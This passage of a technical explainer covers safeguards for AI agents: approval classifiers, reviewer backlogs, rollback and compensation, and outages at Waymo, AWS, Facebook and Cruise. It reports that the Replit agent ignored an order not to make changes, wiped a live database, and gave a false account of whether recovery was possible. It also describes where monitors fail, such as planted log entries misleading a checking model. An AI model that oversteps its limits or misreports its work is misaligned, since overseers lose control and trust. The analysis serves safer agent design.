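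With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's August post has newer results but no new false-alarm rate. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and missed 11%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The 17%, 11% and 7% miss rates come from different test sets, so they don't show a steady improvement.

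Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. If nobody is available to ask, it shuts the agent down instead, according to the earlier post. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions on average to collect 20 wrongful blocks. Three wrongful blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance, but they could happen quickly if the agent kept trying variations of a legitimate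 action that the classifier misjudged.

The halting rule hands the most difficult sessions to people, but in Anthropic's experiment people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. People may pay more attention after an unusual interruption, but neither post includes a test of this. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

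### When requests arrive faster than answers

Suppose a large company's agents normally make 30 requests a minute, and it has 20 reviewers who each handle three a minute. Then an outage raises the number of requests to 120 a minute. The reviewers can answer only 60, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute:

backlog after 10 minutes = (120 − 60) × 10 = 600 requests

delay for a new request = 600/60 = 10 minutes

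If requests then fall back to 30 a minute, the reviewers need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog. More careful reviewing lengthens the delay. If each review took the 33 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured with their best prompt, 20 reviewers could answer only about 36 requests a minute, and the delay after ten minutes would be about 23 minutes.

Expiry times make the problem worse. If the evidence in a request is valid for two minutes and reviewers take the oldest request first, every request they open after the fourth minute has already expired. The software can remove expired requests to save the reviewers' time, but then half of all requests get no answer, and agents that ask again add to the queue.

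*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends monitoring the age of the queue, then pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when it gets too high. The company in the example would need 40 reviewers to keep up. It could also combine requests with the same cause, so one person confirms the outage once instead of answering hundreds of agents separately.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo acknowledges that the delayed responses added to congestion in some cases.

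Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five cars were crowding the intersection outside his home. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays, so we can't tell how many of the stopped cars were waiting for an answer.

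The lights were dark, so the cars weren't acting on a false signal. Each request was reasonable by itself, but the system could handle only occasional requests, not so many at once. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, some of the taxis were blocking each other. Answering requests in order of arrival may not clear such a jam, because a car with permission to go can't move until the one in front does.

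Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. It is also giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the number of requests, but it makes the cars rely on another signal, which could also be late or wrong.

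### A person, a second model or a fixed rule

The three kinds of check tend to catch different mistakes:

| Check | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Known dangers, such as a payment above a set limit | Dangers nobody listed, and false evidence for a permitted action |
| Second model | Unlisted actions that go beyond the user's request | Unclear permission, and false evidence |
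| Person | Problems that need outside knowledge, such as a planned test that explains an alarm | Rare dangers among many routine requests |

A fixed rule is fast and consistent, but it has to control an action's effect. In 52 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a filter checked a command's text instead. A rule that blocks the usual delete command doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a short Python program. A limit that the bank or the file system enforces is much harder to get around.

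A person adds little when asked to check for the same obvious dangers as a good classifier. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier alone would have caught 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and requiring a person's approval as well would have raised that to 943. People are more useful for decisions that depend on information the software doesn't have, provided they have time to find it.

These checks do little about a false signal unless they bring in new evidence. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the decision and keeps out most planted text, but it also means the classifier can't tell whether a broken probe misled the agent. If the payment agent has permission to restart the service during an outage, a classifier of this kind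 would probably approve a restart based on a false report.

Showing the second model the same false report wouldn't help much, because that model would probably believe it too. The planted log entries in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments misled GPT-4.1 in 84% of trials. If GPT-4.1 had used the same logs to check another model's repairs, it would have stopped only about 16% of the harmful ones, even if the two models' mistakes were independent. For an important action, the confirmation prompt should therefore include a fresh reading from a source the agent didn't use.

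## Rollback and compensation

Some harmful actions get past every check, and the company then has to undo as much of the damage as it can. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into what it believes and what it has done to the outside world. An agent's beliefs are text in its context, so software can always restore them by cutting the text back to an earlier point, but this doesn't reverse a payment the agent has made.

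The agent's context has to match the actual state of its payments. Suppose a payment agent sends a merchant $500, and an engineer then resets its context to a point before the payment. The agent has no record of the payment, so it may send the money again. If the engineer instead recalls the money but leaves the context alone, the agent will still treat the merchant as paid.

Restoring an agent from a saved copy can also make it repeat an irreversible action. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, describes how a restored agent may slightly reword a request it has already sent, so that the outside service treats it as new. An idempotency key won't prevent this if the software creates a new key for the reworded request. The restored copy may also contain a one-time approval that the agent has already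 used. The remedy is to record irreversible actions in a separate log, leave that log unchanged during the restore, and give the agent the recorded result instead of repeating the call.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Zhai and colleagues classify actions by how far someone can undo them:

| Class | Meaning | Example from the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A second action restores exactly the earlier state | Moving traffic to the second data centre, then back |
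| Compensable | Another action makes the outcome acceptable but can't restore the earlier state | Blocking an honest bakery, then unblocking it and paying for lost sales |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Sending $100,000 to a thief who withdraws it |

A further class covers actions that change nothing, such as reading a log.

An action can go from reversible to compensable to irreversible as time passes. A company can cancel a transfer before the bank sends it, and may be able to get the money back while it is in the recipient's account, but not after a thief has withdrawn it. Detecting a mistake sooner can therefore make it compensable instead of irreversible.

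Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio*, ρ, which is the share of an agent's tools that are reversible or change nothing. They conclude that, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n of an agent's n actions will be hard to undo. With ρ = 0.8, that would be at least 20 out of 100 actions. But this assumes that the agent uses all its tools equally often. An agent that mostly reads logs might take only two hard-to-undo actions, and one that mostly sends payments might take 90, so a company should count actions instead of tools.

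Software can also look for a way to undo an action before allowing it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (exactly reversible), based on a list that a person writes for each set of tools. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, and the software refuses anything below 0.80. For example, if refunding a payment loses a fee that the list's author rates as a 25% loss, the payment scores at most 0.75, so the software blocks it.

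That strictness can lower task scores. In simulated customer service with six models and three types of business, the check raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations. It helped weaker models with airline bookings, where one model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but the strongest model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. As Kang and colleagues point out, task scores don't measure how much harm the check prevented. A payment company has to make payments that it can't fully reverse, so requiring approval for them is more practical than refusing them all.

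### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced *sagas* in 1987 for database work that takes too long to run as one transaction. A transaction takes effect either completely or not at all, but the database may have to lock records until it finishes, which holds up everyone else. A saga splits the work into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and pairs each with a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If something fails after step j, the software runs the compensations in reverse:

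T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, then Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The order in which software undoes actions matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a folder and then puts a file in it, the software should remove the file first. The algorithm Zhai and colleagues published undoes actions from oldest to newest, which could go wrong in such a case.

Suppose the payment agent pays a merchant's invoice with this saga:

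| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve $500 of the payout budget | Release the reserved $500 |
| 2 | Send $500 to the merchant's account | Ask the bank to return the $500 |
| 3 | Mark the invoice as paid | Mark the invoice as unpaid |

All three steps succeed, but a final check shows that the merchant had changed banks and the $500 went to its old account number, which now belongs to someone else. The software marks the invoice as unpaid, then asks the bank to return the money. The bank refuses because the new account holder has withdrawn it.

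If the software skips the failed compensation and releases the reserved $500, the budget will show money the company no longer has, and another agent could spend it. The software should instead stop, keep the $500 reserved, and tell an engineer which steps it has undone. The invoice is correctly marked as unpaid, since the merchant has received nothing, but the software should also put a hold on it, or another agent may send a second $500 to the same wrong account.

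If the bank hadn't answered at all, the software could retry with the same idempotency key. Instead of rolling back, the company could also pay the merchant at the right account and record the lost $500 as a debt to recover.

A saga also lets other programs see the result of each step before the saga ends, so they may act on a result that the software later undoes.

### Robust Agent Compensation

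The designer of an ordinary saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses them as it works. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, therefore have software outside the agent record each tool call in a log. When a call fails, the software does the following:

1. If the fault looks temporary, it retries after a pause.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
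3. If that also fails, it compensates all the completed actions in reverse order and adds a report to the agent's context.

The report keeps the agent's beliefs consistent with what the software has undone. Developers can specify which tool compensates for which, either in the agent's settings or in the tool's own description. Otherwise, a language model infers the pairing. A model did this in most of the tests, so recovery still depended partly on its judgement.

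Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain ReAct agent, with the same agent given instructions and examples for recovering from failures, and with SagaLLM, a system that plans the whole task in advance. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. On customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline cases and 100% of retail cases, while the agent with recovery instructions succeeded in 82% and 91%. Declining a task counted as a success if the agent left nothing half done.

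They also wrote three problems with failures that the task description didn't mention. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4:

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down briefly | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
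| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the first two must be cancelled | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did much better than an agent left to recover by itself with the weaker model, but with GPT-5.4 the agent with recovery instructions did as well as RAC on these problems. The advantage of separate recovery software may shrink as models improve, though three runs per problem are too few to be sure. No system using the stronger model solved the flight problem, which is the closest to a real saga.

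Compensating actions need a rate limit too, because an agent can carry out many more of them than necessary. On the flight problem with Gemini, RAC averaged 15 compensations per run, although cancelling two bookings would have been enough. It had probably booked and cancelled flights repeatedly, which would be expensive if each cancellation carried a fee. On the permanent breakdown, SagaLLM made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up when Perera and colleagues removed its limits.

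If a compensation fails, RAC stops and reports the error to the user, which is the right response in the $500 example. But if it can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. In the example, if RAC found no way to recall a payment, it would skip that step and release the reserved money. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless tools, such as one that prints text, have no opposite, and an error for each would disrupt normal work. A safer rule would require developers to label every tool as harmless, compensable or irreversible, and have the software ask a person before using an unlabelled one.

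### STRATUS and the severity score

RAC responds to failed calls, but a repair can succeed as a call and still make an outage worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of operations agents that judge a repair by a severity score:

μ = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. Before a repair, the software records the state of the system. The agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score afterwards is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the recorded changes, newest first.

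The score may rise during a repair. In one example, it goes from 12 to 18 while a machine is out of service and ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software version raises it from 15 to 30, so the undo agent restores the earlier state. STRATUS also blocks actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

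Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing on 13 simulated faults, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Faults repaired, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 s |
| Retry from the state the last attempt left | 3 | 1,222 s |
| Undo the last attempt, then retry | 9 | 812 s |

Retrying alone repaired only one more fault, so most of the gain came from undoing failed repairs first. This is good evidence that failed repairs make later ones harder, although the test was small. STRATUS also repaired 9 of 18 faults on a second benchmark, but that result is less convincing. In eight problems, restarting the affected program removed the fault because the simulator no longer recognised the program. A fault caused by a wrong setting or broken hardware would normally survive a restart.

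Chen and colleagues prove that the score can't end up above its starting value after any repair. The proof assumes that each undo is exact and that only the agents' repairs change the score. During a real outage, the fault may also raise the score as it gets worse. Suppose the score would rise from 12 to 20 without a repair, and a good repair holds it at 14. The rule would undo that repair because 14 is higher than 12.

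The score can also be stale. In Microsoft's demonstration, the alert came more than four minutes after the faulty release. If the software checks the score one minute after a bad repair, no new alert has fired yet and the repair stays. After a good repair, old alerts may still be active while the restart briefly triggers a new one, which raises the score and causes the software to undo the repair. Waiting longer makes the comparison more reliable but leaves a bad repair in place for longer. Even a current score doesn't reflect harm that triggers no alert, such as paying merchants twice.

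### Checkpoints before an action

To undo an action, software needs a record of the prior state. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design in which one component decides whether an agent may act, and existing network, identity, device and data controls enforce the decision. Just before an action leaves the system, the software has to save the exact call, an idempotency token and a *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the state from which the agent could resume. Once the action has left, the software can no longer block it and has to compensate for it.

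Tallam also requires any rule that lets the agent change something to specify how to compensate for the change. An action with no compensation needs explicit authorisation.

Full checkpoints take up a lot of space because an agent's context keeps growing. If it grows evenly to 1 megabyte over 1,000 actions, a full copy before each action adds up to about 500 megabytes, while saving only the changes, as Tallam recommends, takes about 1 megabyte. Current systems are less prepared for rollback than for any other part of the design. Tallam built and measured the core of the decision component, but left testing the whole system on real agent tasks to later work.

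Few systems for persistent agents offer any rollback. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 27 do, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's memory or a partly finished task. Ding and colleagues believe even fewer can offset an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The survey covers research its authors selected, so it doesn't show how many commercial products offer rollback.

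### When the rollback relies on a stale signal

A *snapshot* is a copy of a system's state at one moment, so it is out of date as soon as the system changes. Suppose the payment company takes a snapshot of its database at 14:00 and records ten payments a second. At 14:20, the agent finds that a faulty release has written wrong amounts in 1% of the payments since the snapshot. Restoring the snapshot would remove 120 wrong records, but also 11,880 correct ones. The bank has already moved the money, so the database would no longer match the accounts, and the agent might send thousands of payments again.

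Correcting only the 120 wrong records is much safer, and a version check on each correction keeps the rollback from overwriting a record that an employee already fixed by hand. STRATUS reverses changes to individual parts of the system instead of restoring everything. However, its lock keeps only its own agents from making changes at the same time, so it could still overwrite an engineer's change.

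TaskVM, the prototype in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), controls ordinary applications through their screens. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it would restore and which effects it can't undo automatically. If a colleague has changed a document in the meantime, it marks the conflict instead of overwriting the change. In a study with 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more with TaskVM than with a chat interface. The sessions with both interfaces replayed the same agent actions, so the study measured how people felt about recovery, not whether they recovered more successfully.

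Other agents may act on a state before a rollback reverses it. Suppose one agent marks a merchant as verified, a second sends the merchant three payments, and the first then discovers its mistake and removes the mark. Removing the mark corrects the database but does not return the payments. The software needs a record of which agents read the mark, similar to the one Airlock keeps, so that it can also stop or compensate for their actions. RAC compensates for dependent actions before the ones they depend on, but only if the dependent actions are in its log.

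The same problem affects information derived from the withdrawn state. Ding and colleagues describe a repair method that first withdraws everything derived from a bad record, then restores only what passes a new check. The method works only if the system has kept a provenance record for each item, including summaries.

An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping unfinished work private. In *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026), a data-analysis agent works in a separate space and passes on its results only after checks. If an attempt fails, the software discards it before anyone else has acted on it. This suits files and analyses, but a payment has no effect until the bank receives it, so the agent can't try one out in private.

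### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that lets people create and host software online. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission. According to his posts, it still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

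The often-reported explanation that the agent misread empty query results as a sign that something had gone wrong, then panicked, came from the agent itself when Lemkin questioned it. The empty results may well have played a part, but an agent can invent such an explanation, as happened with the errors at JPMorgan, so this one is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command.

There is better evidence that the agent was wrong about recovery. It told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the database, but he tried one anyway and reported that it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups that users could restore with one click.

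The false statement about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand, and a later restore would have erased his new work. Ordinary software can check whether a backup exists, so a user shouldn't have to rely on the agent for that information. The company also needs to test its backups regularly and keep them where the agent can't delete them.

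Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from those used by live applications. An agent that wipes its development database would then leave the live data intact, provided it doesn't also have the password to the live database. Replit also planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, cites a study that confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents among 16,586 reported issues and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. More than 65% happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up software. These are routine tasks for agents, so backing up only before tasks that look dangerous would leave no backup for many of these failures.

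## When the protective action causes the harm

A protective action can do more damage than the fault that triggered it. The best records of this come from conventional automation, which has run large computer systems on fixed rules for much longer than AI agents have. For example, several automatic safeguards worsened Amazon's cloud outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. An AI agent with the same tools and signals could go wrong in the same ways.

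### How Amazon's automation emptied an address record

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the report by Amazon's cloud division, begins with DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. The machines behind that name change constantly, so software keeps the record up to date. Late on 19 October, the following happened in the Northern Virginia region:

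1. A program called the Planner kept producing new plans, which list the machines that should receive traffic and how much each should get.
2. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that updates could continue if one copy failed. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last plan applied.
3. One Enactor passed this check, then ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
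4. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan everywhere, then started a clean-up to delete plans that were many generations old.
5. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this emptied the record.

From 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB in that region got no address and couldn't open new connections. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to step in. They found the cause after 50 minutes, but some of their internal tools had failed too, and they didn't finish restoring the DNS records until 2:25 AM.

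The delayed Enactor made a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. Each update was indivisible, so a record never held a mixture of two plans, but the Enactor didn't compare the plans' ages again when it made the update. A version check then would have rejected the old plan. The clean-up also wrongly treated a plan's age as evidence that nothing was using it. If it had checked directly whether the plan was in use, DynamoDB would have kept running on an outdated plan, which would probably have been a much smaller problem.

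### Failover that removed healthy machines

Restoring the DynamoDB database didn't end the outage. Amazon's launch system holds a lease on each physical server, renews it regularly, and won't start new virtual machines on a server whose lease has expired. This is a sensible precaution, but the renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out and it had to queue them again. Engineers had no prepared procedure for this. They reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and all the leases were back by 5:28 AM.

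The backlog then delayed the network settings for new virtual machines, and some went into service before their settings arrived. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, regularly check each machine's health and stop using those that fail. Now working machines failed these checks, left service, and returned once they passed a later check. This switching overloaded the checking system and delayed its results, which triggered *automatic failover*, which moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres. Failover took more working capacity out of service, and applications that didn't have enough left had connection errors.

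The protective action was thus producing more of the signal that triggered it. Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers turned off automatic failover and put all the healthy machines back into service, which ended these errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM, after launches had recovered. During those four and a half hours, a real failure in a data centre would have needed a manual response, but that was probably a smaller risk than letting failover continue on false readings.

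Hysteresis, such as requiring a machine to pass several checks before returning, would have reduced the load on the checking system but kept working machines out of service for longer.

Some of Amazon's safeguards removed machines that the company couldn't easily replace. In response to the health-check failures, software shut down virtual machines used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, while launching new ones was still difficult. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, tried to replace machines whose login credentials had expired. The replacements couldn't start, and the affected databases got stuck halfway through the change and couldn't answer queries. Amazon finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October. Removing an old machine only once its replacement works is safer, but it requires spare capacity.

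Amazon's support site was designed to fail open by bypassing an account-checking system if that system didn't respond properly. During the outage, the system returned invalid answers instead of errors, so the site accepted them and locked out legitimate customers. A fail-open rule therefore also needs a check that the safeguard's answers are plausible.

### Many machines tripping on one signal

On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance command accidentally disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from each other and from the internet. A tool should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug. A protective rule then made the outage worse (Facebook, 2021).

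Facebook's DNS servers, which tell the internet where to find its services, advertise routes by which other networks can reach them. If a server lost contact with the data centres, it withdrew its routes, on the assumption that its own connection was faulty. Other servers would normally take over. But in one outage all of them lost contact and withdrew their routes, so nobody could reach them although they were still running. A post on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of network engineers, observed that such a rule makes sense for a single server but not when all of them appear to be cut off.

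The withdrawal made recovery harder, although it didn't start the outage and Facebook's apps would have failed anyway because they couldn't reach the data centres. The loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to find the fault. Their normal and backup network connections were also down, so they had to go to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them further. Once the network was back, they restored services gradually because a sudden surge in traffic could have caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for the loss of a whole region, but never for the loss of the entire network between its data centres.

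A simple calculation shows how much a shared signal matters. Suppose the payment company has 20 servers, and each takes itself out of service when it can't reach a central monitor. In any given hour, each server has a 1% chance of a fault in its own connection, and the monitor has a 0.1% chance of failing. If the servers' own faults are independent, the chance that all 20 drop out in the same hour is

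0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

which is effectively never. But if the monitor fails, they all drop out together, and that happens about once every 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks. Testing one server at a time wouldn't reveal this.

The number of servers that trip at once helps show where the fault is. If one server in 20 can't reach the monitor, that server is probably at fault. If all 20 lose contact within a minute, they almost certainly share a cause. That cause might be a broken monitor or a faulty release that has crashed every server. To tell which, the software needs evidence that doesn't pass through the monitor, such as whether the bank is still settling payments.

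The company could also have each server check whether its neighbours have also lost contact before it withdraws. If most have, the servers would stay in service with the last settings that worked and alert an engineer. Those settings may be out of date, but for many services an old answer is better than none. AI agents that use the same model and read the same feed need a similar rule.

### Choosing the safe state

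On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then moved forward about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with her trapped underneath.

The car moved as part of a maneuver meant to bring it to a safe state. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to make the car either pull over or stay still after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

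Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the accident, found that the car had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). After she fell, little of her body except her legs was in view of the car's laser sensor, and the car failed to locate her, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024). The manoeuvre also had little benefit, because the car was already in the lane next to the curb. The car failed to recognise this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

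The cost formula for thresholds suggests a better rule. Let q be the chance that someone is under the car, H the harm from moving if so, and B the harm from blocking the lane when nobody is there. Staying still is better when

q > B/(B + H)

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay still whenever the chance of dragging someone, q, is above about 0.1%. The chance is far higher than that right after the car hits a pedestrian it can no longer locate, whether the impact was at the front or the side. The software could therefore have made the right choice by treating a missing pedestrian as a reason not to move, even if it misclassified the impact.

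Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the car would have remained stationary with the update. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to three years. Ordinary test driving could easily miss such a rare fault, so engineers need to simulate unusual collisions.

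Stopping can also cause harm. During the 2025 power cut in San Francisco, stopped Waymo taxis blocked traffic. The best action is usually one that does little harm even if the signal is wrong. For example, a payment agent alerted that server 4 is corrupting payments can stop sending traffic to the server and leave its data untouched. Wiping the server and reinstalling its software would be a good response only if the alert were true, and would destroy the evidence needed to find out.

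### A ladder of responses

Software can often slow or restrict an agent without shutting it down. Straiker's *AI Agent Kill Switch*, a page by a security vendor, lists options that include cutting off an agent's tools, suspending its session, isolating it and taking it offline. The payment company could use a ladder like this:

| Step | What happens to the agent | Evidence needed | How the step can do harm |
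|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | It may take two actions a minute instead of 20 | One unusual reading, even if unconfirmed | It delays a genuine repair |
| Switch to read-only | It can investigate and propose repairs but can't change anything | A flagged action, or an important signal that has gone stale | A half-finished repair stays unfinished |
| Pause | It stops at the next safe point and keeps its notes | Repeated flags, or agreement between independent detectors | Nobody is handling the outage until a person takes over |
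| Isolate | It loses its passwords and network access | Signs that an attacker controls it or that it is spreading false data | Other agents that depend on it may fail |
| Stop | Software ends the agent, and only a person can restart it | Confirmed harm that the milder steps can't contain | Unsaved information about its work may be lost |

The steps needn't come in order. If there is strong evidence that an attacker controls the agent, the software should isolate it at once instead of slowing it down first.

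The amount of evidence needed for each step follows from its costs and benefits. Suppose a step prevents a share e of the loss L and costs C when nothing was wrong. If p is the probability of harm, the step's expected benefit is

p × e × L − (1 − p) × C

Take a possible loss of $100,000. Slowing the agent prevents half of it and costs $20 in a false alarm. A pause prevents 95% and costs $500, and a full stop prevents all of it and costs $5,000. Comparing the expected benefits gives these ranges:

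| Probability of harm | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.04% | Do nothing |
| 0.04% to 1.1% | Slow down |
| 1.1% to 47% | Pause |
| Above 47% | Stop |

A stop requires much stronger evidence than a pause because it prevents only $5,000 more in losses than a pause does, but costs $4,500 more if the alarm is false. The difference in required evidence would shrink if a pause were less reliable, for example because a hijacked agent could ignore it.

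Isolating an agent also requires knowing which one is responsible. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argues that this is harder than stopping the agent. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), JetStream Security says its new product can reversibly shut down one agent without affecting others by revoking that agent's access rights. Even if the product works as the company claims, it won't help when the logs lead operators to the wrong agent, or when other agents have already acted on the responsible agent's output.

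### Caps on protective actions

After its outage, Amazon announced a "velocity control mechanism" that will limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. Once a load balancer reaches the limit, it will have to keep using some machines that appear unhealthy.

AWS doesn't give the size of the cap, but a company can work out an upper limit for its own servers. If it has N servers that can each handle K payments a second, and customers are making D payments a second, the most it can remove without overloading the rest is

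N − D/K

rounded down. With ten servers that each handle 100 payments a second and a total demand of 700, the company can remove three. If it removes four, the other six would have to handle about 117 each. They would slow down and fail their own health checks, and without a cap, the software would remove them too. At night, with a demand of 300, it could remove seven. The cap should therefore change with demand, or stay low enough for the busiest hour.

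Unlike an ordinary rate limit such as a token bucket, a cap limits a safeguard, so it also slows mass stops that are justified. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and stopping them all would have taken 14 minutes under a cap of 50 stops a minute.

The delay matters little when servers have simply crashed. If all ten are down, taking them out of service doesn't help customers, because there is nowhere else to send their payments. The delay matters much more when machines are still running but doing harm, as when servers record wrong amounts or an attacker controls the agents.

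Suppose an alarm says that an attacker has hijacked 1,000 agents. Each hijacked agent would do $1,000 of harm a minute, and each needless stop costs $500. The software may stop 50 agents a minute, and after five minutes an engineer decides whether to stop the rest or call it off. The costs are then:

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all 1,000 at once | $500,000 | $0 |
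| Stop 50 a minute until the engineer decides | $125,000 | About $4.4 million |

On these figures, the cap is worthwhile only if fewer than about 8% of such alarms are true. When an alarm is true, most of the loss comes from agents that keep acting until the software reaches them.

The ladder helps here because the software can cap the drastic steps and leave a milder one uncapped. If making an agent read-only for five minutes costs $20, restricting all 1,000 at once in a false alarm costs $20,000. In a real attack, the restriction would prevent nearly all the harm, provided it is enforced outside the agents and they can't get around it. The engineer then has time to find out whether the signal is true before anyone shuts the agents down. But in a real outage, five minutes without repairs could cost much more than $20 per agent, so a few agents with narrow permissions might need an exemption.

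A cap on how much capacity safeguards can remove should apply to each safeguard or to the whole company, depending on what relies on that capacity. Amazon plans to cap each load balancer separately, which makes sense if each application has its own load balancer. Safeguards that remove machines from one shared pool also need a shared cap, just as a group of agents needs a shared rate limit.

### Offering the agent a safe alternative

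Blocking an action often leaves the task unfinished. The security company Check Point recommends *agentic steering*, in which software compares each planned action with the agent's original task, blocks dangerous actions and tries to suggest a safe way to continue. The Finnish trade publication ETN reports that in Check Point's own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any safeguards.

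The finding is plausible, but it is weak evidence by itself. It comes from a vendor that promotes the approach, and ETN reports no figures. ETN also notes that the experiments took place in a research setting and didn't test a commercial product.

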